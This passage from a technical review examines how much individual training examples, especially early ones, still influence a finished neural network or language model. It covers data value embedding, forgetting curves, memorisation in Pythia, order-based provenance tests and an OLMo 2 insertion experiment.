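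The two halves of this claim are supported by different experiments. Schioppa and colleagues measured a growing distance between runs, but they reapplied the change at every step. Deng and colleagues removed examples from a single step and reported the size of the errors, but not the size of the true effects.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) came closer to running the missing experiment in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained two identical copies of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, changed one copy's parameters slightly at a chosen step, and gave both the same training from then on. They then measured the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two final models' parameters. A barrier indicates that the models ended in different valleys of the loss surface.

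Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the network's initial scale produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that a tiny change early in training could produce a substantial barrier, while later changes had far less effect.

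Two networks can look different just because the same units appear in a different order. To check for this, Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's, but the barriers didn't shrink. The networks' internal representations of the same images also differed. The early changes had probably altered what the networks learned.

However, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, whereas it did in the experiments by Schioppa and colleagues. The difference may be due to the single change, or to the networks and starting points. The distance therefore does not always grow exponentially, and two runs can end in different valleys even when it doesn't.

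Neither study of small changes removed a training example. If removing one from the first few steps has a similar result, it would change that run a lot but in a nearly arbitrary way, much as changing the seed would. Averaging over many seeds would probably cancel most of this effect, so the example could matter a great deal to one model and very little on average.

Sensitivity doesn't always decrease with more training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a BERT model on five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive to small changes in two of them. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo more sensitive when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. An example near the start of fine-tuning could therefore be hard to trace even if the model has already trained for a long time.

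### When predictions stay accurate

Errors need not keep growing if training converges. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies algorithms whose repeated steps converge to a fixed point. Under standard conditions, the error of the unrolled derivative may rise at first but then shrinks, eventually at the same rate as the distance to the fixed point. Language-model training usually stops before it converges, so this result gives little reason to expect errors to shrink there. Wang, Song and colleagues prove a bound on the error of data value embedding, their method for scoring an example at the step where the model saw it.

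Averaging over many data orders can also make predictions more stable. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) trained finished models further, with and without each chosen example. They averaged the results over 100 random data orders and compared them with several kinds of score. Gradient dot products were often accurate at first but became less so as training continued. The accuracy of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA did not decline, and sometimes improved, but it never matched the best results of the simpler scores.

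This seems to conflict with the results for BERT and the ResNet, where Hessian-based scores also lost their accuracy. But Schioppa and colleagues predicted the outcome of training on one fixed data order, while averaging removes much of what is specific to a single run. The stable results also came mainly from small networks trained on tabular data, and all the methods were much less accurate on SST-2 and CIFAR-10. Both studies changed the example's weight throughout the further training, so neither tests the effect of a document that the model saw only once, much earlier in training.

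MAGIC made accurate predictions for a ResNet-9 over a run of about 600 steps, so predictions don't always fail after a few hundred steps. But Ilyas and Engstrom removed little data and chose training recipes that keep the derivative smooth. For language models, they added a small constant inside the square root in Adam's step, which keeps the derivative from growing too large. Their language models were also already pretrained, so the method didn't have to follow the unstable start of training.

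Lee and colleagues trained their language model from scratch, and exact derivatives stopped giving good predictions much sooner. With 256 text blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also gave poor results in some tests, but the batch size and the number of steps often changed together, so the experiments don't fully separate their effects. Lee and colleagues tried larger constants inside the square root to stabilise the calculation over the full run, but with those settings the model never learned to solve the arithmetic problems.

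## Measuring influence by when an example was seen

MAGIC's exact derivatives require a new backward pass for every query, and they become unreliable over long runs. A method that needs less compute scores each example at the step where the model saw it and reuses the result for any query, so researchers can compare early and late examples across a whole run. Other researchers have asked when an example helps the model most, or how far it moves the model towards its final parameters. These questions can have different answers even for the same run.

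### Data value embedding

The unrolled formula multiplies an example's gradient by a factor for every later step, then by the query's gradient. Only the last term depends on the query, so Wang, Song and colleagues compute the rest once and store it as the example's data value embedding. This vector estimates how the final parameters would change if training skipped the example at the step where it was used. The example's score for any query is then the dot product of this vector and the query's gradient.

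They approximate each batch's Hessian by adding up ggᵀ over its examples, where g is an example's gradient. The embedding e of an example from step s then follows from the embeddings of later examples:

e = ηₛ g − ηₛ Σ (gₜ · g) eₜ

The sum covers every example in every later step, where gₜ and eₜ are that example's gradient and embedding. The calculation works backward from the last step to the first. No steps follow the last one, so its embeddings are the learning rate times the gradient.

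The dot product gₜ · g explains why similar later examples reduce an earlier one's score. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, an early example has the gradient (2, 0), and one more step follows. If the later example also has the gradient (2, 0), its embedding is (0.2, 0), and the early embedding is

(0.2, 0) − 0.1 × 4 × (0.2, 0) = (0.12, 0)

If the later gradient is (0, 2), the dot product is zero and the early embedding stays at (0.2, 0). Ten later steps on examples with the gradient (2, 0) would leave only about 0.6% of that embedding.

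With this displacement, the model may still know the subject just as well, but the early document makes less difference because the model learned the same thing from later ones. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on different material erases what a model has learned. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. After one epoch, the highest-scoring passage was a similar one about the history of a war. The query passage itself ranked first after the second and third epochs.

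Because the approximation uses ggᵀ, which is the same for g and −g, a later gradient of (−2, 0) would also reduce the early embedding to (0.12, 0). At ordinary learning rates, the method therefore can't predict that a change in the parameters will grow, and SOURCE has the same limitation.

The recursion requires every example's gradient from the step that used it, so Wang and colleagues store the gradients during training. To save space, they include only the linear layers, treat each layer separately, and project its gradient down to 1,024 numbers with the same two-sided projection that LoGra uses. They applied this to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The stored vectors took up 171 GB, about the same as LoGra's, but computing them was about 16 times as fast because LoGra has to recalculate every gradient at the end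 of training.

### A bound on the error

Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of the unrolled formula that doesn't grow with the length of the run. It covers the formula with the true Hessian, not the errors from approximating or projecting it. For a run of T steps, the learning rate at step t must be C/√(Tt), where C is a constant, and the largest curvature at that step can be at most Λ/√t. If no gradient is longer than G, and L limits how quickly the Hessian changes as the parameters move, then

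error in the final parameters ≤ (32/3) G² C³ L e^(CΛ)

The result depends largely on the learning-rate condition, which keeps the sum of all the learning rates below 2C however many steps there are, so a longer run can't move the model further. The exponential limit that Schioppa and colleagues proved would also stop growing under this condition. Real schedules usually don't meet it. Wang and colleagues trained their language models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a warm-up of 2,000 steps and then a gradual decay. Doubling the length of a run with that kind of schedule roughly doubles the total learning rate.

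The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If all four constants equal 1, the limit is about 29, even though the same proof shows that the runs with and without the example end at most 4 apart.

### The check on handwritten digits

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits, using plain gradient descent. They picked 100 random images and, for each one, retrained the network with that image left out of either the last epoch or all the epochs, keeping the batch order the same. The scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects in both cases, while influence functions had almost none after ten epochs. For a convolutional network, the scores' Spearman correlation with the true effects was 0.82 when the image was left out of the last epoch and 0.68 when it was left out of all ten.

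These tests provide little evidence about early examples. Little training follows an image seen in the last epoch, and leaving an image out of every epoch mixes early and late effects. The tests also used full gradients and the optimiser that the formula assumes, while the language-model experiments used neither.

### Three phases of pretraining

Wang and colleagues estimated how much each training batch affected the final Pythia-410M model's loss on held-out text from the Pile, then divided each estimate by the learning rate at that step. The resulting scores were very high in an opening phase that coincided with the warm-up and took up less than 4% of the run. They then stayed low for a long time before rising gradually through the last part of training. GPT-2 showed the same three phases on the Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

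Wang and colleagues attribute the opening phase to gradients that were large at first and quickly shrank. Smaller gradients later in training mean lower estimated curvature, so later steps erase less of the large early changes. After the opening phase, gradients changed much more slowly, and the amount of training that followed an example mattered more. When the researchers tracked groups of examples across checkpoints, the earliest group's influence dropped sharply but stayed above that of later groups. Examples from the low phase lost influence more gradually and ended with less than later examples.

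These estimates use a formula for plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with AdamW. The formula ignores how AdamW rescales gradients, so it may exaggerate the peak at the start of training, when gradients were largest. Deng and colleagues found that data value embedding, which uses this formula, was less accurate than their AdamW version. In a digit classifier, assuming the wrong optimiser accounted for a larger share of the error late in training. Correcting the formula may therefore help least with early examples, whose scores are also the most distorted by the linear approximation.

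The choice of optimiser can change an example's true value as well as the estimate of it. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) compared values obtained by retraining with Adam and with plain gradient descent and found a correlation of only 0.058. Seed noise may explain part of that disagreement.

The final rise doesn't always occur. Wang and colleagues didn't find one when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile. They did find one when they continued training on Wikipedia articles for three epochs, possibly because the model overfitted that smaller dataset.

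They also tested whether the phases are useful for choosing data. At each step, they drew twice as many examples as they needed and trained on the half whose gradients best matched those of held-out text. Selecting examples this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. The opening phase alone gave about half. Better batches at the start therefore seem to improve the final model, but this doesn't show that any particular early document still affects it.

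### When the model learns a new distinction

An example's effect can also depend on what the model is learning at the time. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) trained small models, leaving out each of 256 training examples for one epoch at a time. They measured each example's effect relative to the others in the same epoch, because all the effects shrank as training converged. Between 65% and 98% of the examples, depending on the model and dataset, kept about the same relative influence throughout. The rest mattered more early on, mattered more later, or fluctuated.

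Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence can peak or change sign when a model learns a new distinction. They use the Bayesian influence function, which measures how two losses vary together across parameter settings near a checkpoint. During such a transition, the settings may include some solutions that make the distinction and some that don't. If a share p of them make it, the influence score gains an extra term:

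p(1 − p) × change in the example's loss × change in the query's loss

Each change is the difference in average loss between the two kinds of solution. If making the distinction lowers the example's loss by 0.4 and raises the query's loss by 0.2, the term is −0.02 when p is 0.5 and about −0.007 when p is 0.9. This term can briefly make an otherwise positive score negative. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and its connection to gradient descent is unproven.

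Lee, Smith and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. At first, training on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow", because both are animals, and made it worse on "pine". When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse on "sparrow" too. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern of losses. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results.

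They then removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning "cat", while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. They measured the loss only during those 100 epochs, so the experiment shows that timing matters but doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

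Influence changed similarly in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. At first, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this influence soon became negative as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as the second "B" in "A B ... A B", began to strengthen by step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. This timing roughly matches earlier findings about when Pythia models develop the internal circuit that copies repeated patterns.

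In a further experiment, Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million parameters and gave the pattern-completing tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps. When they did this from step 4,000 or 5,000, the copying circuit formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the unaltered run. When they did it from the start or from step 1,000, the circuit formed late or never became stable. Because the comparison run gave no tokens extra weight, some of this early disruption may come from the general sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found at the start of training.

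A Bayesian influence score at a checkpoint measures how the model would respond to giving an example more weight, even if the model hasn't seen the example yet. It doesn't measure how much a document seen much earlier still affects the model. Methods that add up scores over training can hide sign changes, because an example that helps at one stage and does equal harm at another gets a total of zero. This is mainly a problem for TracIn and for repeated data, since a document that appears once contributes only one term to an unrolled score.

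### Movement towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use no query at all. They measure how much closer a training step brings the model to the parameters it will have at the end of the run:

contribution = squared distance before the step − squared distance after it

If a model's only parameter ends at 10, a step from 0 to 1 contributes 100 − 81 = 19, while a step from 8 to 9 contributes 4 − 1 = 3. A step away from 10 contributes a negative amount. To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser.

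The study covered 18 training runs of 143,000 steps each. Six were of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other twelve used different starting parameters or data orders. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution rose after the early steps, peaked around step 40,000 and then declined. The share of examples that moved the model away from its final parameters was mostly below 1% for the first 70,000 steps, then rose to between 8% and 10% near the end. The average contribution also peaked in the middle of training for the other Pythia sizes, except the 160-million-parameter model, which had one early peak and one late peak.

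The kind of text also mattered. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, literature was more common among the top contributors early on, and science and computing became more common later. But the top contributors varied more across model sizes. When Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores for held-out text from a single subject, the results depended on the subject and didn't consistently show the same shift.

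The early results are the least certain. Nishida and colleagues had checkpoints only every 1,000 steps for most of the run, so they treated every example between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the earlier one. They checked this approximation in the 70-million-parameter model by repeating three stretches of training and saving a checkpoint at every step. The Pearson correlation between approximate and exact contributions was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000.

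The scores also depend heavily on the chosen end point. Replacing the final parameters with those from step 140,000 hardly changed the rankings (Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the originals), but using those from step 30,000 lowered the correlation to −0.55. Four of the five stretches in this test came after step 30,000, so for those four the model had already passed the new end point.

### Why the results for the opening phase differ

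Wang and colleagues found their highest scores at the start of training, while Nishida and colleagues found low contributions there in most of the Pythia models. Both results can be correct because the scores measure different things.

| | Data value embedding | Movement towards the final parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | How the final model's loss on a query would change if the model had skipped the example | How much closer the example's step brought the model to its final parameters |
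| Learning rate at that step | Divided out | Included |
| Effect of later steps | Included | Not included |
| Start of the run | High | Low in most models |
| End of the run | Usually rising | Falling in most models |

The learning rate alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose two examples have the same gradient, but the model trains on one early in the warm-up, at a twentieth of the peak learning rate, and on the other at the peak. Ignoring the effect of later training, data value embedding divided by the learning rate gives them the same score. If the direction to the final parameters is also the same, the early example's contribution is only about a twentieth as large. The learning rate can also make the results differ late in training, when it falls again. Contributions also shrink then because the parameters are closer to their final values.

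A small movement towards the final parameters can have a large effect on the finished model if it changes the course of later training, while a large movement makes little difference if later examples would have produced it anyway.

The two opening phases also cover very different amounts of text. The first 2,000 steps in Wang and colleagues' run used about 33 million tokens, an amount that the runs studied by Nishida and colleagues processed in 16 steps. Neither study removed individual examples from the start of a language model's training and then retrained the model to the end, which would have measured the examples' actual effect on the finished model.

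## Testing whether the final model still recalls early text

Researchers can test for lasting effects without estimating influence, by checking whether a model still gives an early text an unusually high probability or can reproduce it word for word.

Researchers test whether a model still recalls early text in two ways. To draw a forgetting curve, they insert a text that the model hasn't seen into training, then measure how well the model predicts it at later checkpoints. To look for an order effect, they leave training unchanged and compare texts by when the model saw them. If training gradually erases texts, the model should assign lower probability to early texts than to similar late ones. Both methods measure only how training on a text affects the prediction of that same text, not its influence on other queries.

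### Forgetting curves

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting curves for language models of several sizes in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They paused training on a collection of Wikipedia articles, trained once on a held-out batch, and resumed the original training. As it continued, they tracked how often the model's top prediction was correct for tokens in that batch.

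The share fell quickly at first and then levelled off. In the first three epochs, the average change from one measurement to the next was on the order of a percentage point, and in the last three it was at most about a tenth of that. Tirumala and colleagues call the lowest level the forgetting baseline, and it was higher in larger models. In a model with 125 million parameters, the baseline was nearly the same whether the batch was added at epoch 14, 39 or 63. Repeating the batch before resuming training raised the baseline slightly, but spacing out the repeats made almost no difference.

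A high baseline is weak evidence of lasting recall, because a model that had never trained on the batch would also predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more of them. The result also depends on the measure. In many of the experiments, the probability the model gave to the correct tokens kept falling after the share of correct top predictions had levelled off.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) dealt with the first problem by comparing models trained with and without the inserted examples. They counted an example as forgotten once a chosen attack, such as membership inference, no longer exceeded a set success rate. In one test, they trained an image classifier on a batch containing ten copies of the extra examples at epoch 50. Over the next ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps, the precision of membership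 inference (the share of flagged examples that really were members) fell to roughly 65%.

For speech and language models, they inserted canaries, made-up strings drawn at random from a large set of possible ones. They then ranked the possible canaries by the model's loss and calculated

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

Each one-point drop in exposure makes a canary twice as hard to guess. In a speech model, exposure for canaries with 20 copies in the training data fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after their removal, making them about 330 times as hard to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a 110-million-parameter language model trained on web text for one epoch, exposure fell to chance level within 10,000 steps.

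The models forgot an example more slowly if it had many copies or was unusually hard to learn. Model size had little effect in the image experiments, unlike in the tests by Tirumala and colleagues.

### Why randomness in training matters

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that randomness in the later training data may explain forgetting. An observer who knows the starting parameters, the full dataset and the order of the batches can repeat the training with and without a particular example and see which result matches the finished model. This works as long as the two results differ at all. In a test on images of clothing, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs for examples that the model had seen in epoch 5.

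An observer without that knowledge has to separate the example's effect from everything else that could have varied. In the earlier one-parameter model, the first of the 22 steps changed the final parameter by 0.033. If the 21 later values are random with a standard deviation of 1, they make the final parameter vary with a standard deviation of about 0.23. This is seven times the first step's effect, so only someone who knows all 21 values can detect that effect with certainty.

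They also proved a limit for a model that estimates an average by gradient descent. Two runs begin at the same point, but one takes its first step on a value v and the other on −v. Both then continue on random data with covariance Σ. The Rényi divergence between the two distributions of possible models limits how well an attack can tell them apart. After k steps, with a learning rate below 1/2, the divergence of order α is at most

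(2α / k) vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

The limit falls as training continues. It is higher when v is far from the rest of the data, which fits the slower forgetting of unusual examples.

In more complicated models, an example's effect may never fade. Jagielski and colleagues built a clustering problem in which a single outlier determined which of two solutions the algorithm reached. The algorithm kept that solution as more data arrived, and an attack could detect the outlier with 97% accuracy.

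### Memorised sequences in Pythia

The Pythia models are well suited to studying order effects because their developers published the exact order of the training data. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues expected the models to memorise later texts more often. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

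They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If such sequences occur independently and at a constant average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The counts fit this distribution very well, both for the model trained on the full dataset and for the one trained on a version without near-duplicates. They concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, so developers can't prevent it by putting sensitive texts first. They still suggested putting such texts early, because developers would then have more time to notice a problem before the run ended.

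Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same family of models and did find an order effect. They measured the log-probability of whole sequences instead of exact reproduction, and used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation = change for training texts − change for held-out texts

The test compares how much the model improves on a group of training texts and on held-out texts, from just before it trains on the first group to a later checkpoint. For example, if the average log-probability per token rises from −3.00 to −2.80 for the training texts and from −3.05 to −2.90 for the held-out texts, the gains are 0.20 and 0.15, so training on those particular texts accounts for an estimated 0.05. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

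Lesci and colleagues grouped the training texts into blocks of 1,000 steps and followed them through the first epoch. Training on a block generally raised the probability the model assigned to its texts immediately, but many early blocks had no statistically significant gain left at the end of the epoch. The final blocks had the largest gains. On average, the remaining gain stopped shrinking about 25,000 steps after the model saw the texts. They sampled only 100 sequences from each block, so they could have missed small gains that lasted.

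### Correlating probability with training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a more sensitive order test for a different purpose, to show that one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a reused parchment that still bears traces of its erased writing. They expected later training to similarly weaken the traces of earlier texts without removing them completely.

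The test uses a sample of texts from a known training run. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the texts' log-probabilities under the model being tested and the training steps at which they appeared. It is positive if later texts tend to be more probable.

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and this variation can hide the effect of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore subtract an unrelated reference model's log-probability for each text from that of the model being tested. The table shows how much this helped in a test on 20 million tokens with the version of Pythia 6.9B trained without near-duplicates. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as large if the model were unrelated to the training run.

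| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia 6.9B, trained on the data with duplicates | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The best reference was a model of the same size that had trained on nearly the same texts in a different order.

The p-values are exact if the developer shuffled the data before training. If the model is unrelated to the training run, its probabilities have no connection with the shuffled order, and any other order was equally likely. A tester can randomly reassign the training steps to the texts, recompute the correlation, and repeat this 999 times. The real correlation is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 results, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest. This is true whatever the texts contain, and even if the unrelated model trained on the same texts, as long as it saw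 them in an independent order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues save time by calculating p-values from the known distribution of a Spearman correlation under random ordering instead of running the shuffles. This also lets them report p-values far smaller than any practical number of shuffles could give.

The tests covered five families of Pythia and OLMo base models, trained on datasets of 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and over 40 models fine-tuned from them. For the fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions were Pythia derivatives with 1.4 billion parameters. Three of these had become much worse at predicting the original pretraining text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their base models. Every OLMo derivative had a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Unrelated models tested against the Pythia training orders all had p-values above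 0.1.

The test also seems to have exposed a labelling error. The published Pythia 2.8B model supposedly trained on the data without near-duplicates showed no sign of that data's order, but it did match the order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The correlations behind these tiny p-values were very small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 texts would arise by chance about one time in six, but across a million texts the probability is below 10⁻²².

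A positive correlation shows that a text's probability depends on when the model saw it, but doesn't measure how much the model gained from it. A model that had gained equally from every text would have a correlation of zero. But if the order of old texts is still detectable after much more training, at least some of those texts must still affect the model. OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch, and the order of that epoch was still detectable with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, OLMo 1.7, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion tokens, although the test needed 256 million tokens of text. Both models may have seen some of the texts again, because the extra training went beyond the first epoch.

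Evidence of training order seems to fade sooner in text that a model generates. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted how often short strings in text generated by Pythia 6.9B matched a sample of the first 100,000 training batches, then correlated the match counts with batch order. With 19.2 million generated tokens, the median p-value was 0.0003 for the checkpoint at step 100,000 but 0.29 for the one at step 143,000.

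### Inserting the same texts early or late

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, into which they inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. They randomly assigned each text a number of copies, from zero to 256. In six of the runs, they also controlled the timing by inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training.

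The final model showed no memorisation of the texts when they were inserted only in the first quarter of the run. When they were inserted only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had seen the copies spread across the whole run. This difference also reflects spacing, since copies confined to one quarter are closer together. Comparing the first and last quarters avoids this problem.

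Wei and colleagues also measured recall every 2,000 steps for texts with 256 copies. In all four quarter runs, the log-probability of inserted Wikipedia passages rose as the copies arrived, peaked once the model had seen them all, and then declined. The model's preference for inserted sentences over paraphrases of them followed the same pattern.

Because the researchers chose when to insert the texts, differences between the texts can't explain the result. However, timing also determines the learning rate at which a model is trained on a text, and these runs don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of learning rate.

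*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes a possible exception. The models seemed to have memorised passages from Project Gutenberg books more strongly when the passages appeared in the first 9 trillion tokens of pretraining than in the next 3 trillion, though the report calls this a potential effect. The developers had also tried to prevent verbatim recall, which stayed at the same level as for books the models hadn't been trained on.

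### Why Pythia's first test found no order effect

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, a group that includes *Pythia*'s first author, say that later work with better methods has confirmed the original hypothesis. The first result can still be correct for what it measured, because exact reproduction is much less sensitive than average probability.

Loss can reveal memorisation that is too weak for the model to reproduce the text. If a model's loss on a text is 2 nats per token, it gives a particular 32-token continuation a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats per token, close to the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 insertion experiment, would nearly double that probability, but the model still wouldn't reproduce the text. The same reduction would be easy to detect when averaged over a million texts. In a Hubble model with 8 billion parameters, loss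 revealed memorisation of Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, while exact reproduction did so only after 16.

The Poisson test could also miss a gradual trend, because it uses only the overall distribution of counts, not the order of the batches. Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per batch rose steadily from 4.75 to 5.25 during training. The variance of the counts would be about 5.02, compared with 5 if the rate were constant, so a Poisson distribution would still fit almost perfectly.

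The few texts that a model can reproduce may also respond differently to later training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined 128 sequences for each of several Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Each final model could reproduce half of its sequences. At a series of checkpoints, they simulated a training step and measured whether the other data in the batch raised or lowered the loss on each sequence.

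In Pythia 1B, other data tended to counteract the memorisation of sequences with more than five copies in the training data. This effect began around step 256 and grew until the end of training. For memorised sequences with five copies or fewer, it was close to zero on average. If later training has little effect on these rare sequences, their position in the training order should matter little.

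This explanation has a weakness. Eichin and colleagues chose sequences that the final model could still reproduce, which excluded any it had memorised and then lost.

Another finding suggests that the model didn't learn all these sequences from their exact copies. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the loss was already lower on the rare memorised sequences than on comparable ones. If a sequence has five copies at random positions, the chance that any of them falls in the first 1,000 steps is about 3%. The model had probably learned from similar texts, or the wording was easy to predict. Biderman, Khan and colleagues also say that when a model seems to have memorised a text after one exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a common pattern. In such cases, the position of the exact copy would have little effect on whether the model can reproduce the text.

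### From many texts to one

An order effect across a whole dataset provides almost no information about any single document. Suppose someone picks two random texts from the training data and guesses that the model saw the more probable one later. If the correlation between probability and training order is 0.1, the top of the range that Kuditipudi and colleagues found, the guess will be right about 53% of the time. If the correlation is 0.01, that falls to about 50.3%.

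It is also hard to tell whether a model trained on a particular text at all. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, membership inference, which tries to determine this, barely does better than guessing on Pythia models. This suggests that most sequences leave no detectable trace of their own. Repeated texts are an exception, because a model can often reproduce them. Even when these tests find nothing, a text may still have some effect on the model, since further training can bring back text that the model seemed to have forgotten.

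## Separating the age of an example from the learning rate

Most order tests compare early and late texts in the final model. When the learning rate declines during training, an early text's effect has had longer to fade, but it also started out larger. The final effect is a product of two factors:

effect at the end = initial effect × share that survives

If early texts have a larger initial effect than later texts but a smaller share of it survives, both can affect the final model equally, even though the model has lost most of what it learned from the early texts.

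### The design of the OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues measured both the age of an example and the learning rate when they repeated OLMo 2 1B's mid-training on 50 billion tokens. The learning rate started at about 0.000074 and fell linearly to zero, so later documents got smaller steps.

They collected documents mainly from arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then formed 7,814 pairs of documents from the same source that had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training began. They randomly chose one document from each pair to insert, and spread the insertion points evenly over the run, excluding its first and last 1%.

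Documents already in the training data would make the comparison less clear, so the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data and replaced 156 candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document from each pair inserted once.

A document's gain is its average log-probability per token in the altered model minus that in the Allen Institute's model. For each pair,

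effect = gain of the inserted document − gain of the held-out document

The second subtraction removes changes that both documents share, such as those from training on other papers in the same field. The effect was positive in 85.4% of pairs.

### Two differences that cancel

In the final model, the timing of an insertion made little difference. Over the first 90% of the run, each 1,000-update delay in the insertion raised the effect by 0.00036 nats per token, for a total rise of about a third of the average effect of 0.0221. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model forgot almost nothing over as many as 45 billion tokens of further training.

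The checkpoints lead to a different conclusion. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints in each run. Just before insertion, the average effect was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. It jumped at the next checkpoint and then declined. In the table below, the last column is the product of the previous two.

| When the model saw the document | Initial effect, nats per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
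|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

The initial effect was about 3.9 times as large for the early documents, but the share that survived was about 3.9 times as large for the late ones, so the remaining effects were almost equal. Both models trained on the same data after each insertion, so the decline in effect can't come from the comparison model learning the same material later.

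When the researchers combined all the insertion times, 68% of the initial effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These shares are upper bounds because the checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the insertion, when the effect had already begun to fade. For example, if the early documents' effect peaked at 0.10 rather than the measured 0.0843, then 18% of it survived, not 21%.

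The cancellation depends on this particular schedule. If the learning rate declined differently, early documents could end up with a larger or smaller effect than late ones.

### Measuring age by learning rate

The number of later updates is a poor measure of an example's age when the last updates barely change the model. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that finds web pages by generating their identifiers. How much the model forgot a page tracked the sum of the learning rates after it saw the page, not the number of steps. It retained some pages equally well even though 5,900 steps followed them, because the learning rate during those steps was low. It retained pages best when it saw them late in training, but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn from them.

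By this measure, the early documents in the OLMo 2 experiment were much older than the late ones. On average, about 83% of the run's total learning rate came after documents inserted before update 4,000, compared with about 1% for those inserted after update 20,000. Yet the late documents lost 18% of their initial effect. If the effect shrank by a fixed proportion for each unit of learning rate, they would have lost only about 2%. This suggests that an effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

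AdamW's weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at each step, explains little of the fading. With the published settings, it would shrink even the first update's contribution by less than 9% over the whole run. Most of the fading must come from what the model learned from later batches.

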